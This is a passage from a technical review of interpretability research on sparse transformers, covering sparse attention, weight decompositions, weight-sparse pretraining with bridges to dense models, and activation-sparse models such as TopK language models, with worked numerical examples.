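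A simpler rule would let each token attend only to its k highest-scoring predecessors. Draye and colleagues found that imposing this rule after training breaks a model. The rule also gives every token the same number of edges, and even k = 1 would leave more edges than their sparse version of GPT-2 has.

### How much performance the model loses

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention edges kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
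| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Perplexity, original to target | 32.5 to 33.1 (2% higher) | 9.5 to 9.9 (4% higher) |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Both models finished within 0.01 of their target losses, which for OLMo-7B means a perplexity 3 to 5% above the original's. Draye and colleagues decided in advance to allow a small drop in performance and stayed within that limit, so their description of the result as sparsity "without sacrificing performance" is not quite accurate. The sparse OLMo-7B also scored close to the original on several standard benchmarks.

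Draye and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's weights. For OLMo-7B, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a smaller set of matrices that are added to them.

The texts were short. Those used with GPT-2 were 64 tokens, only a few sentences, and the sparse model has fewer than ten open edges per head for the whole passage. Those used with OLMo-7B were 512 tokens, a quarter of what the original model can handle. In a preliminary test, Draye and colleagues trained dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version, with about 0.4% of its edges, found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the dense one. This result is encouraging, but they leave contexts of 64,000 tokens or more as an open problem.

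### Smaller circuits in a different model

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail that changes the answer. They swapped in activations from the altered prompt, one component at a time, to see which components mattered. Then they counted how many of the top-ranked components they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When the task was to copy a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads and the sparse version needed 9. In the other tasks, which were completing sentences with the right name, choosing a later year, and filling in Python documentation, sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

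The reduction in heads is stronger evidence than the reduction in edges, because training had already removed more than 99% of the edges, leaving far fewer for a circuit in the sparse model to use.

Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to explain. These graphs show that information moved between tokens but not why, and an edge between two features can pass through dozens of heads that each need their own explanation. Draye and colleagues fitted cross-layer transcoders to the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and asked how the word "large" leads to "small" in "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads carried 80% of the effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. They could then show that features for "opposite" and "large" made those five heads attend to the right token. On average, an edge in the sparse model's graphs passed through 3.4 times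 fewer heads, and computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. They couldn't repeat this on OLMo-7B because training cross-layer transcoders for it would have taken too much compute.

These circuits describe the new, sparse model. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2, only 40 to 50% were the same. Individual attention edges overlapped by 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for heads paired at random. They expected this because they aimed to reorganise the computation. But a developer who wanted the circuits to describe the model people use would have to deploy the sparse version, since the circuits offer only clues about the original.

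Barez and colleagues list the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation. A developer who already does a lot of post-training may find it harder to keep attention sparse during later training than to do this fine-tuning. The tests cover models trained to predict ordinary text, and later training for conversation or reasoning could reopen the gates unless it also included the penalty. The method leaves the MLPs dense, so polysemantic neurons remain a problem.

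*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses further training more narrowly, to concentrate one chosen behaviour in fewer connections. Each round removes up to 30% of the remaining connections between attention heads and MLPs, starting with the least important. It then trains a small adapter to match the original model's outputs through the connections that are left. The method keeps the cut only if accuracy falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity rises by no more than 5%.

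Across four behaviours and eight models of up to 4 billion parameters, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those the best existing method found in the unchanged models. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of connections in the 19 circuits small enough to allow it, and in 11 of them no smaller subset was sufficient. But perplexity rose by a median of 9% on text that the procedure had not checked. Only the chosen behaviour became easier to trace, so a safety reviewer would have to know in advance which behaviour to look for.

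### Splitting a weight matrix into sparse paths

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) starts from the weights and can split a single matrix without further training. A weight matrix W maps a row of input activations h to the output hW. Yan and colleagues look for sparse matrices A and B whose product is close to W. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a path through one middle unit, which connects a few inputs to a few outputs.

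Take a matrix with three inputs and three outputs:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 |

Two middle units come close to reproducing it:

| | Reads (column of A) | Writes (row of B) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 × input 1 + 1 × input 2 | 1 × to output 1, 2 × to output 2 |
| Unit 2 | 1 × input 3 | 3 × to output 3 |

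W has eight nonzero entries, and A and B have six between them. For the input (1, 2, 1), W gives (4.1, 8.2, 3.1). Unit 1 has an activation of 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and unit 2 has an activation of 1, so together they give (4, 8, 3). Removing unit 1 leaves (0, 0, 3), so the path through it contributed (4, 8, 0). Yan and colleagues usually replace a unit's activation with its average instead. If unit 1's average were 1, the output would be (1, 2, 3).

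The approximation drops three small entries. That does little harm for this input, but suppose input 3 is usually about 50. Its missing entries would then add 5 to output 1 and 10 to output 2. One extra connection, letting unit 1 also read 0.1 × input 3, would restore both. Whether that connection is worth having depends on the activations the model usually produces, so Yan and colleagues measure the error on a sample of calibration text:

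minimise E‖hW − hAB‖² subject to ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K

K is the total number of nonzero entries allowed. Finding the best solution is computationally intractable, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate procedure from model compression. It improves A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed, setting the smallest entries to zero along the way.

They also tried a version that uses no text and only approximates W. With three quarters of the nonzero entries removed, its relative error from the original weights of a GPT-2 matrix was 0.37, compared with 0.42 for the version that uses text. But it raised the model's loss more, because it used connections on inputs that seldom matter.

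To extract a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated contribution to the right answer, then use ablation to test whether the top-ranked units are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

### Parameter decomposition, another way to split weights

SWD limits how many connections each path has, but every path is active on every token. In parameter decomposition, each piece can connect to all the inputs and outputs, but the aim is for only a few pieces to matter on any one token.

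*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version of a method for splitting a network's weights into simple parts, only a few of which are needed at a time. It notes that older ways of factorising weight matrices can reproduce a network without producing such parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the next step, which was to use smaller parts and train a function to predict how important each one is on each input.

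*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model. The method expresses each weight matrix as a sum of pieces u vᵀ, each of which reads from direction v and writes to direction u. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder, and as few as possible should matter for a given token.

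Removing any combination of the unimportant pieces should also leave the output almost unchanged. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together could wrongly count these two among them. Removing either one alone shifts the output by 5, so the method has to count both as important. It can't test every combination, so during training it searches for the partial removals that change the output most and adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

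Bushnaq and colleagues' model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 matter at each token position. With all the pieces included, the loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original, and matches the original's after 82% of its pretraining. With only the important pieces, the loss is between 2.94 and 3.02, which matches the original's after 8 to 12% of its pretraining. The 0.04 rise in the sparse OLMo-7B's loss may therefore represent more lost training than one would expect from a 4% rise in perplexity, although the two models are too different for a direct conversion.

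Removing pieces rated unimportant can also badly damage the model's predictions. After a 20-step search for damaging removals, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, a complete breakdown. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but this much sensitivity makes it harder to treat those pieces as irrelevant.

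Parameter decomposition does have an advantage in attention layers, because it can find mechanisms spread across heads. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, a pair of pieces acts across several heads to make tokens attend to the ones just before them. Someone who studied each head separately would find only fragments of this mechanism.

The pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but the clear advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues matched the two methods' training objectives. A more lasting difference is that the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers made eight times as many available, whereas transcoders filled most of a larger dictionary by splitting broad features into narrower ones.

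### Comparisons on a single matrix

Yan and colleagues compared SWD with transcoders and parameter decomposition by replacing one MLP matrix at a time. Their tests included three Qwen2.5 models and the much larger Qwen3.5-27B. The table shows how much text each method processed to produce the replacement used for circuit tests. The SWD replacements have half as many nonzero weights as the original matrices.

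| Model | SWD | Transcoders | Parameter decomposition (modified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16,384 tokens | 2 million | 4 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,024 | 25 million | 17 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,024 | 25 to 34 million | 4 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 25 million | 17 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 | 67 to 134 million | 200 million |

All these replacements changed the model's loss by about 0.002 or less, but SWD needs much less data. On Qwen3.5-27B, the loss fell slightly with SWD. Such small changes are only weak evidence of fidelity, because the rest of the model is intact.

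SWD's circuits also had fewer connections on every task tested. In one GPT-2 test, a sparser SWD version needed 12,303 connections to preserve the model's preference for later years, while a transcoder needed 184,320. Counting connections favours SWD because each transcoder feature connects to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs of the matrix, so 184,320 connections amount to only 48 features. SWD still did better on GPT-2 when Yan and colleagues counted units instead, which is better evidence.

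They then ran a fairer test for transcoders, which normally imitate a whole MLP rather than one of its matrices. When each method replaced a complete MLP in GPT-2, SWD often needed fewer connections, but the transcoder did about as well in several comparisons based on the number of units or on how much behaviour the circuit preserved.

The comparison with parameter decomposition also needs care, because SWD's circuits beat those of a modified version, not the original. Bushnaq and colleagues' original version never reproduced the GPT-2 matrix well enough to compare circuits, even after 1.6 billion tokens, so Yan and colleagues changed its objective to matching the matrix's output instead of the whole model's predictions.

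Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found similar trouble when they applied the original objective to single matrices in larger models. They asked a language model to spot the odd one out among five texts, four of which activated the same piece. With the original method's pieces from a Gemma 2 2B matrix, the language model was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Their method raised this to 62%. It learns features of the model's activations alongside the pieces, and uses each feature to switch one piece on or off. It is also trained to reproduce the matrix's own output, which gives it a more direct training signal in a deep model.

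Cao and colleagues call SWD "limited in interpretability", but did not test it. Yan and colleagues' evidence on its interpretability is thin. They looked at six important units from the later-years task and found that four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. The labels came from just 2,048 tokens of text. Many of the printed excerpts describe lobsters and include plenty of body lengths and dates, so units that respond to numbers would be easy to find. Yan and colleagues also point out that a different calibration text, starting point or sparsity level could produce different units.

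### Replacing every matrix at once

Small errors add up when SWD replaces the whole network. Yan and colleagues split all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, keeping 26.8 million nonzero weights out of about 85 million. The resulting model had a loss of 3.90 (perplexity 49). They then kept the zeros fixed and trained the nonzero weights on ordinary text, which lowered the loss to 3.44 (perplexity 31).

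A sparse model they trained from scratch, with nearly the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. SWD and the repair used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used to train that model, but this count leaves out the text on which OpenAI had already trained GPT-2. The model trained from scratch was also only a little over halfway through its planned training. SWD therefore takes little additional training for someone who already has a dense model, but the comparison doesn't show that it is a better way to train a sparse one. The comparison also provides little evidence about extreme sparsity, because about a third of the weights survived, whereas Gao, Rajaram and colleagues keep as few as one in a thousand.

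Before the repair, the paths approximate GPT-2's own matrices, but the complete replacement predicts text much worse. After the repair, the replacement predicts well, but its weights have been tuned to make up for one another's errors, so its circuits describe a new model rather than GPT-2. As with sparse attention, a developer would have to deploy the new model for its circuits to describe what users run. GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, is the largest model that Yan and colleagues, Bushnaq and colleagues or Cao and colleagues have split up in full.

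## Pretraining with sparse weights, and bridges to ordinary models

Sparse Weight Decomposition looks for simple paths through the dense weight matrices of a trained model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead force nearly all the weights to zero during pretraining, so the model learns with few connections from the start. They released the work in November 2025, and it appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. They trained their models only on Python code, which GPT-4 base models generated for the purpose. Most of their models have eight layers and read 256 tokens at a time.

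### Keeping only the largest weights

At each training step, the optimiser first updates all the weights as usual. The procedure then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix, using the same fraction for every matrix, and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose four weights are 0.90, −0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and only two may be nonzero. The two smallest in magnitude are set to zero, leaving 0.90, −0.03, 0 and 0. The optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so they can become nonzero again. If the next update changes the second weight to −0.02 and the third to 0.04, the third is kept and the second is set to zero.

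Gao and colleagues found that models learn much better if they start dense and gradually become sparse. The number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. They also multiply the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights. This factor doubles when L0 falls to a quarter of its previous value. Without this adjustment, starting dense brought no benefit.

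The models also have mildly sparse activations. They keep only the largest quarter of the activations at most points inside each layer. Some activation sparsity improved the tradeoff between capability and readable circuits, but too much made it worse.

The model keeps one dense part, a table with a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, which adjusts the prediction using only the most recent token. The table is large but easy to understand, since each entry is the amount one token adds to or subtracts from another's score as the next token. Because the table covers common token pairs, the sparse weights don't have to memorise them.

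If the number of nonzero weights is fixed, widening a model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons. For example, 10,000 nonzero entries average ten per row in a matrix with 1,000 rows, but five per row in one with 2,000. Each neuron in the wider model can therefore do a smaller part of the computation, and there are more possible connections for training to select from.

### Cutting the model down to one task

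To measure how readable the models are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the right quotation mark. In another, it has to choose between `.add` and `+=`, depending on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

For each task, they search for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. The units they can remove, called nodes, are single neurons, single numbers inside an attention head, or single coordinates (channels) of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes.

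Each node gets an adjustable number, which keeps the node if it is positive and removes it otherwise. Training adjusts these numbers, with the model's own weights frozen, to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A switch between "keep" and "remove" has no useful gradient, so the search borrows the slope of a smooth curve in its place. Afterwards, it looks for the number of nodes that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The result depends a lot on the search settings, so Gao and colleagues run 256 searches for every combination of model and task.

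They also rescale the circuit's final scores, because pruning often leaves its probabilities too high or too low. They say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

Removed nodes stay at their average activation over all the pretraining text. This is stricter than using the average over the task's prompts, which would preserve anything those prompts share. It can also identify steps that Draye and colleagues' paired prompts might miss. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them would never reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name.

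### Circuits sixteen times smaller

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had the same pretraining loss. Averaged across tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Removing those circuits while leaving the rest of the model in place badly damaged performance, so the tasks depend on them. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the reduction in size but found that pruning can produce circuits that work differently from the full model.

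Three changes affect the balance between capability and circuit size:

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

The second row is encouraging because it means developers can improve both at once by making the model wider. But Gao and colleagues compared only models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights, and they had trouble keeping circuits small beyond tens of millions. Barez and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in November 2026. The third row is also a concern, since frontier developers train on as much good text as they can get.

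The sparse model that Yan and colleagues trained from scratch gave mixed results. On two of their four tasks, its circuits were about as good as those from their decomposition of GPT-2. On the other two, completing sentences with the right name and filling in Python documentation, removing the circuits hardly hurt the model or even helped it. The model was much less sparse than OpenAI's and had no activation sparsity, so this isn't a direct test of OpenAI's recipe, but it suggests that moderate weight sparsity may not be enough.

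### How the model closes a string

The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It determines whether a string should end with `")` or `')`, depending on whether it began with `("` or `('`.

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP layer | 2 channels read, 2 neurons, 2 channels written | 6 |
| One attention head in a later layer | 2 channels read, 1 query, 1 key, 1 value, 1 channel written | 3 |

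The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, records the two kinds of opening token in different channels. The first MLP layer then combines this information into two new channels. One says whether the token opens a string at all, and the other says which kind of quotation mark it has. With simplified values, they look like this:

| Token | Opens a string? | Which kind? |
|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 1 |
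| `('` | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

The first channel determines where the attention head attends, and the second determines what it copies. The head's query at the last token is a positive constant, so the opening token gets the highest score. If that score were 6, and 19 other tokens each scored 0, the opening token would receive more than 95% of the attention. The head would then write about 1 for a double quotation mark or about −1 for a single one. The sign determines which closing token the model outputs.

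To test the claim that the query is constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value for all the pretraining text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Most of the query's effect therefore doesn't depend on the text.

The channel the head writes to also has a clear meaning outside the task. Across the pretraining text, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this example because it is unusually clean.

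The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think a researcher might have found this circuit by reading the weights, without starting from a task, because there are so few edges to check. That would be a big advantage over circuit methods that need a known behaviour to start from.

Their other two worked examples are messier, even though they chose all three because they looked simple. In the version of the set-or-string task that always names the variable `current`, one attention head copies that name to the place where the code sets the variable's value. When `current` appears again, a second head uses the copied name to find that place and retrieve the type. The numbers these heads use for the task have 100 edges to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues think this circuit may be hard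 to understand without examples of the task.

### Predicting a failure from the mechanism

The third circuit decides whether a list should end with `]` or, if it is a list inside another list, with `]]`. It works in three steps:

1. The embedding marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head gives all tokens equal weight, so its output is the average number of opening brackets per token. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth.
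3. A second head compares the average with a threshold. If it is high enough, the model predicts `]]`.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.075. In a text of 20 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so the model answers correctly in both cases. But if a nested list makes the text 40 tokens long, its two brackets give an average of only 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly predict a single `]`.

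Gao and colleagues saw this when they tried longer lists with the complete, unpruned model. As the lists grew, the depth channel's activation fell and the model started closing nested lists with one bracket. They also caused the opposite error by putting a comment with a stray `[` before a flat list, which made the model predict `]]`.

The failure on long lists also appeared in dense models of similar capability. This is some of the best evidence that a sparse model's circuits can teach researchers about ordinary models, because they would have had little reason to test long lists without seeing the circuit. The shared failure doesn't prove that the dense models also average their brackets, since a different method of counting could also fail on long lists. Gao and colleagues also found that tokens with high loss in the dense model tend to have high loss in the sparse one, with a correlation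 about as strong as between two dense models that started from different random weights.

The simple three-step account leaves out parts of the model. The channels it includes have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts that Gao and colleagues omitted have another 1,217. One omitted layer amplifies the depth signal, so they scaled up the signal by hand to compensate for removing it. They warn that this kind of adjustment can hide superposition, though they think the layer was just redundant here. They say they are "reasonably confident" in this account and "confident" in the one for strings.

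A label alone can be an incomplete explanation. The depth channel, for example, has different values outside a list, inside one list and inside two nested lists, so a researcher has to explain how strongly it is active as well as when.

### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit covers one task, but the same weight may do other things in other tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters across ordinary text.

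They set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". The researchers then restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. They call this share the recovery. They also restore the weight everywhere *except* where the rule applies, which gives the inverse. The rule's score is

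min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, so here it is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the "import or from" rule had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

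Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero MLP weights from two sparse and two dense models. The middle column below gives the share that passed on one new sample of text. For the last column, they scored each weight's rule on ten more samples and counted the weight only if its average score was high enough and reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the robust test |
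|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (children's stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (same stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense (web text and other sources) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Their workshop abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives higher figures of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which match the middle column. The robust rates are better evidence, because a weight can pass on one sample by luck. They are about half the abstract's figures for the sparse models, but only a sixth to a twelfth of its figures for the dense ones. In Pythia-70M, only 47% of the variation in scores came from real differences between weights, compared with 85 to 90% in the sparse models. The rest depended on which text the researchers used.

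The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they share an architecture and training text. OpenAI's model was also trained on code, which may be easier to describe with rules about tokens.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but they count the zeros, which need none. Any model that is 99% zeros would meet that standard, however obscure its other weights were. About 85% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's model failed the robust test. Some of these weights probably do have a simple role that the rules can't express, because the rules depend only on nearby tokens and can't represent meaning or whether a string is still open. The absolute rates also changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the ranking of the four models stayed the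 same.

Looking at weights can show more than looking at neurons. One neuron in OpenAI's model seems to detect numbers, but its nine input weights have different roles, with separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

These results fit Leo Gao's comment in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. OpenAI also acknowledges that large parts of its sparse models remain unexplained.

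### Bridges to a dense model

Nobody uses the sparse models described so far for ordinary work. Bridges are an attempt to carry their readable circuits over to an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues train a new sparse model alongside the dense one and connect the two before each attention and MLP layer.

Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. A bridge is much like an SAE, except that its features are also the activations of the sparse language model, which has to compute each set of features from the previous one using few connections.

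Let d and s be the dense and sparse activations at one of these points, f the encoder and g the decoder. Training combines three kinds of loss:

1. The usual loss for predicting the next token, so that the sparse model learns the language.
2. A reconstruction loss, which keeps f(d) close to s and g(s) close to d.
3. The bridging losses that Hu and colleagues later adapted for transcoder adapters. One model starts the computation and the other finishes it, with f or g translating in between, and the result should match the dense model's own predictions.

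Ideally, the two models would be interchangeable in any combination of layers. A model with four attention layers and four MLP layers has 2⁸ = 256 such combinations. Gao and colleagues train only on combinations that switch from one model to the other once, so a combination that switches back and forth could still fail.

They tested the bridges by using a channel they understood in the sparse model to change the dense model's behaviour. First, they measured how the channel's activation differed between the actual prompt and one that calls for the other answer. Then they multiplied the difference by the channel's row in the decoder, corrected for the two models' different scales, and added the result to the dense model's activations. For example, if the channel is 3 for a double quotation mark and −2 for a single one, the difference is −5. A decoder row of (0.1, −0.4) would turn this into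 a change of (−0.5, 2.0) in two dense activations. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controlled how much of the change they applied.

In the first experiment, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the researchers changed the channel that records the kind of quotation mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

The second experiment used a channel that recognises lines that begin with words such as `if` or `while` and so should end in a colon. The prompt ended in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line. When the researchers changed the channel to indicate that the line said `while True`, the dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker.

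Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose each channel by hand, and both experiments used the same dense model, with only four layers. The results show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that influences the relevant choice. They don't establish that the two models share a mechanism, because the dense model may compute that direction differently and may not use the rest of the sparse circuit.

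Later public work on bridges is also small. Drori released code for training them, and the model card *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* describes a two-layer bridged sparse model trained on 3 billion tokens of simple stories. The LessWrong post *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a different method with a similar goal. It makes the connections between transcoder features exactly sparse, so two features are either connected on every prompt or not at all. The method doesn't require a second language model, but its implementation in the post uses a very large amount of memory.

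### Why frontier models won't have sparse weights

A model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 needs far fewer multiplications than a dense model of the same size, but it doesn't run proportionally faster, because AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second with these units and about 60 trillion with its other units. When the nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix, the fast units spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero, and the slower ones have to fetch each weight separately.

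Chips designed for sparse models would help only partly, because they would need extra wiring to send any weight to any destination, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse models of this kind can never match the efficiency of dense ones, even on such chips. A regular pattern of zeros, with at least two in every group of four weights, suits existing chips better. But it at most doubles the speed, and half the weights could still be nonzero.

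Training is even harder because the procedure computes an update for every weight, including the 999 in 1,000 it is about to set to zero, to determine which should be among the largest. The optimiser also stores running averages for all of them, and the model spends much of its training in a fairly dense state. Gao and colleagues believe better engineering could solve many of these problems, but they estimate sparse models currently need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability.

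### Two ways forward

The first proposal is to train a series of sparse models up to about the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and use them as model organisms. Biologists study fruit flies partly because much of what they learn also applies to other animals. Similarly, if transformers of different sizes share the same circuits, a catalogue of circuits from sparse models would help researchers understand other transformers. In their summary on the Alignment Forum, Gao and colleagues say their main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size. Leo Gao has since suggested a nearer target, an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, from 2018.

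This plan depends on small and large models solving problems in similar ways. The shared failure on long lists hints that they sometimes do, but closing brackets is much simpler than the behaviour that worries safety researchers. In a comment on the summary, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and say people may need other AI systems to understand them. They also accept that some behaviour may have no simple description.

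Their second proposal is to explain only some of a frontier model's behavior. A bridged sparse model could match the dense model on a narrow set of important behaviors, such as deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals, instead of on all its text. This would take less compute, and Gao and colleagues think it could be useful in safety cases. But someone has to choose the behaviors in advance, and a sparse model trained on known examples of deception may not match the dense model on kinds of deception those examples don't cover.

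## Pretraining with sparse activations

Unlike weight sparsity, which limits how many connections a model has, activation sparsity limits how many features can be active on each token. It leaves the weight matrices dense, which suits ordinary AI chips. This approach makes something like an SAE, which is normally separate from the model, a step in the model's own computation.

An ordinary SAE reconstructs an activation vector x only approximately, as x̂, but the model keeps computing with x. If x̂ records that a passage is in French but misses that it is sarcastic, the model can still use the sarcasm, and someone reading the features wouldn't know. If the model has to compute with x̂ instead, later computation can use only the features kept in x̂, so training has to find features that carry the information the model needs. This also removes an ambiguity that Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues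 (2025) point out in *TopK Language Models*. When an SAE has no feature for a concept, researchers can't tell whether the SAE missed it or the model never represented it.

Training chooses what the features stand for, so people still have to work out their meanings afterwards, unlike in layers trained on human labels.

### Early attempts

Researchers at Anthropic tried a softer form of sparsity first. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in each MLP layer with

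SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each activation by its share, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with a neuron to itself keeps its strength, while one spread over many neurons shrinks. SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, restored the performance, but probably by letting hidden information through. If SoLU shrinks a whole vector because its features are spread out, normalisation enlarges it again.

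In blind tests, people found a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models with up to 40 layers, compared with 35% in ordinary models. However, they looked only at each neuron's strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the test because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it is weakly active.

Codebook features close that route by making every feature either fully on or off. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) replaced each activation vector with the sum of the few most similar vectors from a learned library. The models were existing language models fine-tuned to work this way, so strictly speaking this was a retrofit. In a small model trained on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, library entries identified the current state with 97% precision, compared with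 71% for the best neurons. The method did less well on ordinary text. With eight active entries per attention head, the loss of a 410-million-parameter model rose from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. In the same month, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract readable features from a finished one-layer transformer, which leaves the model's performance unchanged.

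### TopK language models

Takahashi and colleagues made the sparse step part of pretraining. At the end of most layers, their models keep the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 numbers in the hidden state and set the rest to zero. The last two layers stay dense; making them sparse as well raised the perplexity of an eight-layer model from 16.1 to 19.4.

The models start dense and become sparse over the first fifth of training. During this period, they multiply each value outside the top 64 by a factor that falls steadily from 1 to 0, so a value of 0.8 would count as 0.8 at the start, 0.4 halfway through and 0 at the end.

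A wider hidden state can make up for the sparsity:

| Eight-layer model | Width of hidden state | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,024 | 14.7 |
| Dense | 2,048 | 11.2 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 16.1 |
| TopK | 2,048 | 12.3 |
| TopK | 4,096 | 10.2 |

Doubling the width more than offsets the penalty from sparsity, but a dense model of the same width still does better. The penalty also grows with depth. At a width of 2,048, TopK raised perplexity by 10% with 8 layers, 19% with 16 and 25% with 24. Keeping 512 numbers instead of 64 lowered the narrow eight-layer model's perplexity only from 16.1 to 15.8, so most of its penalty must come from something other than how few numbers it keeps.

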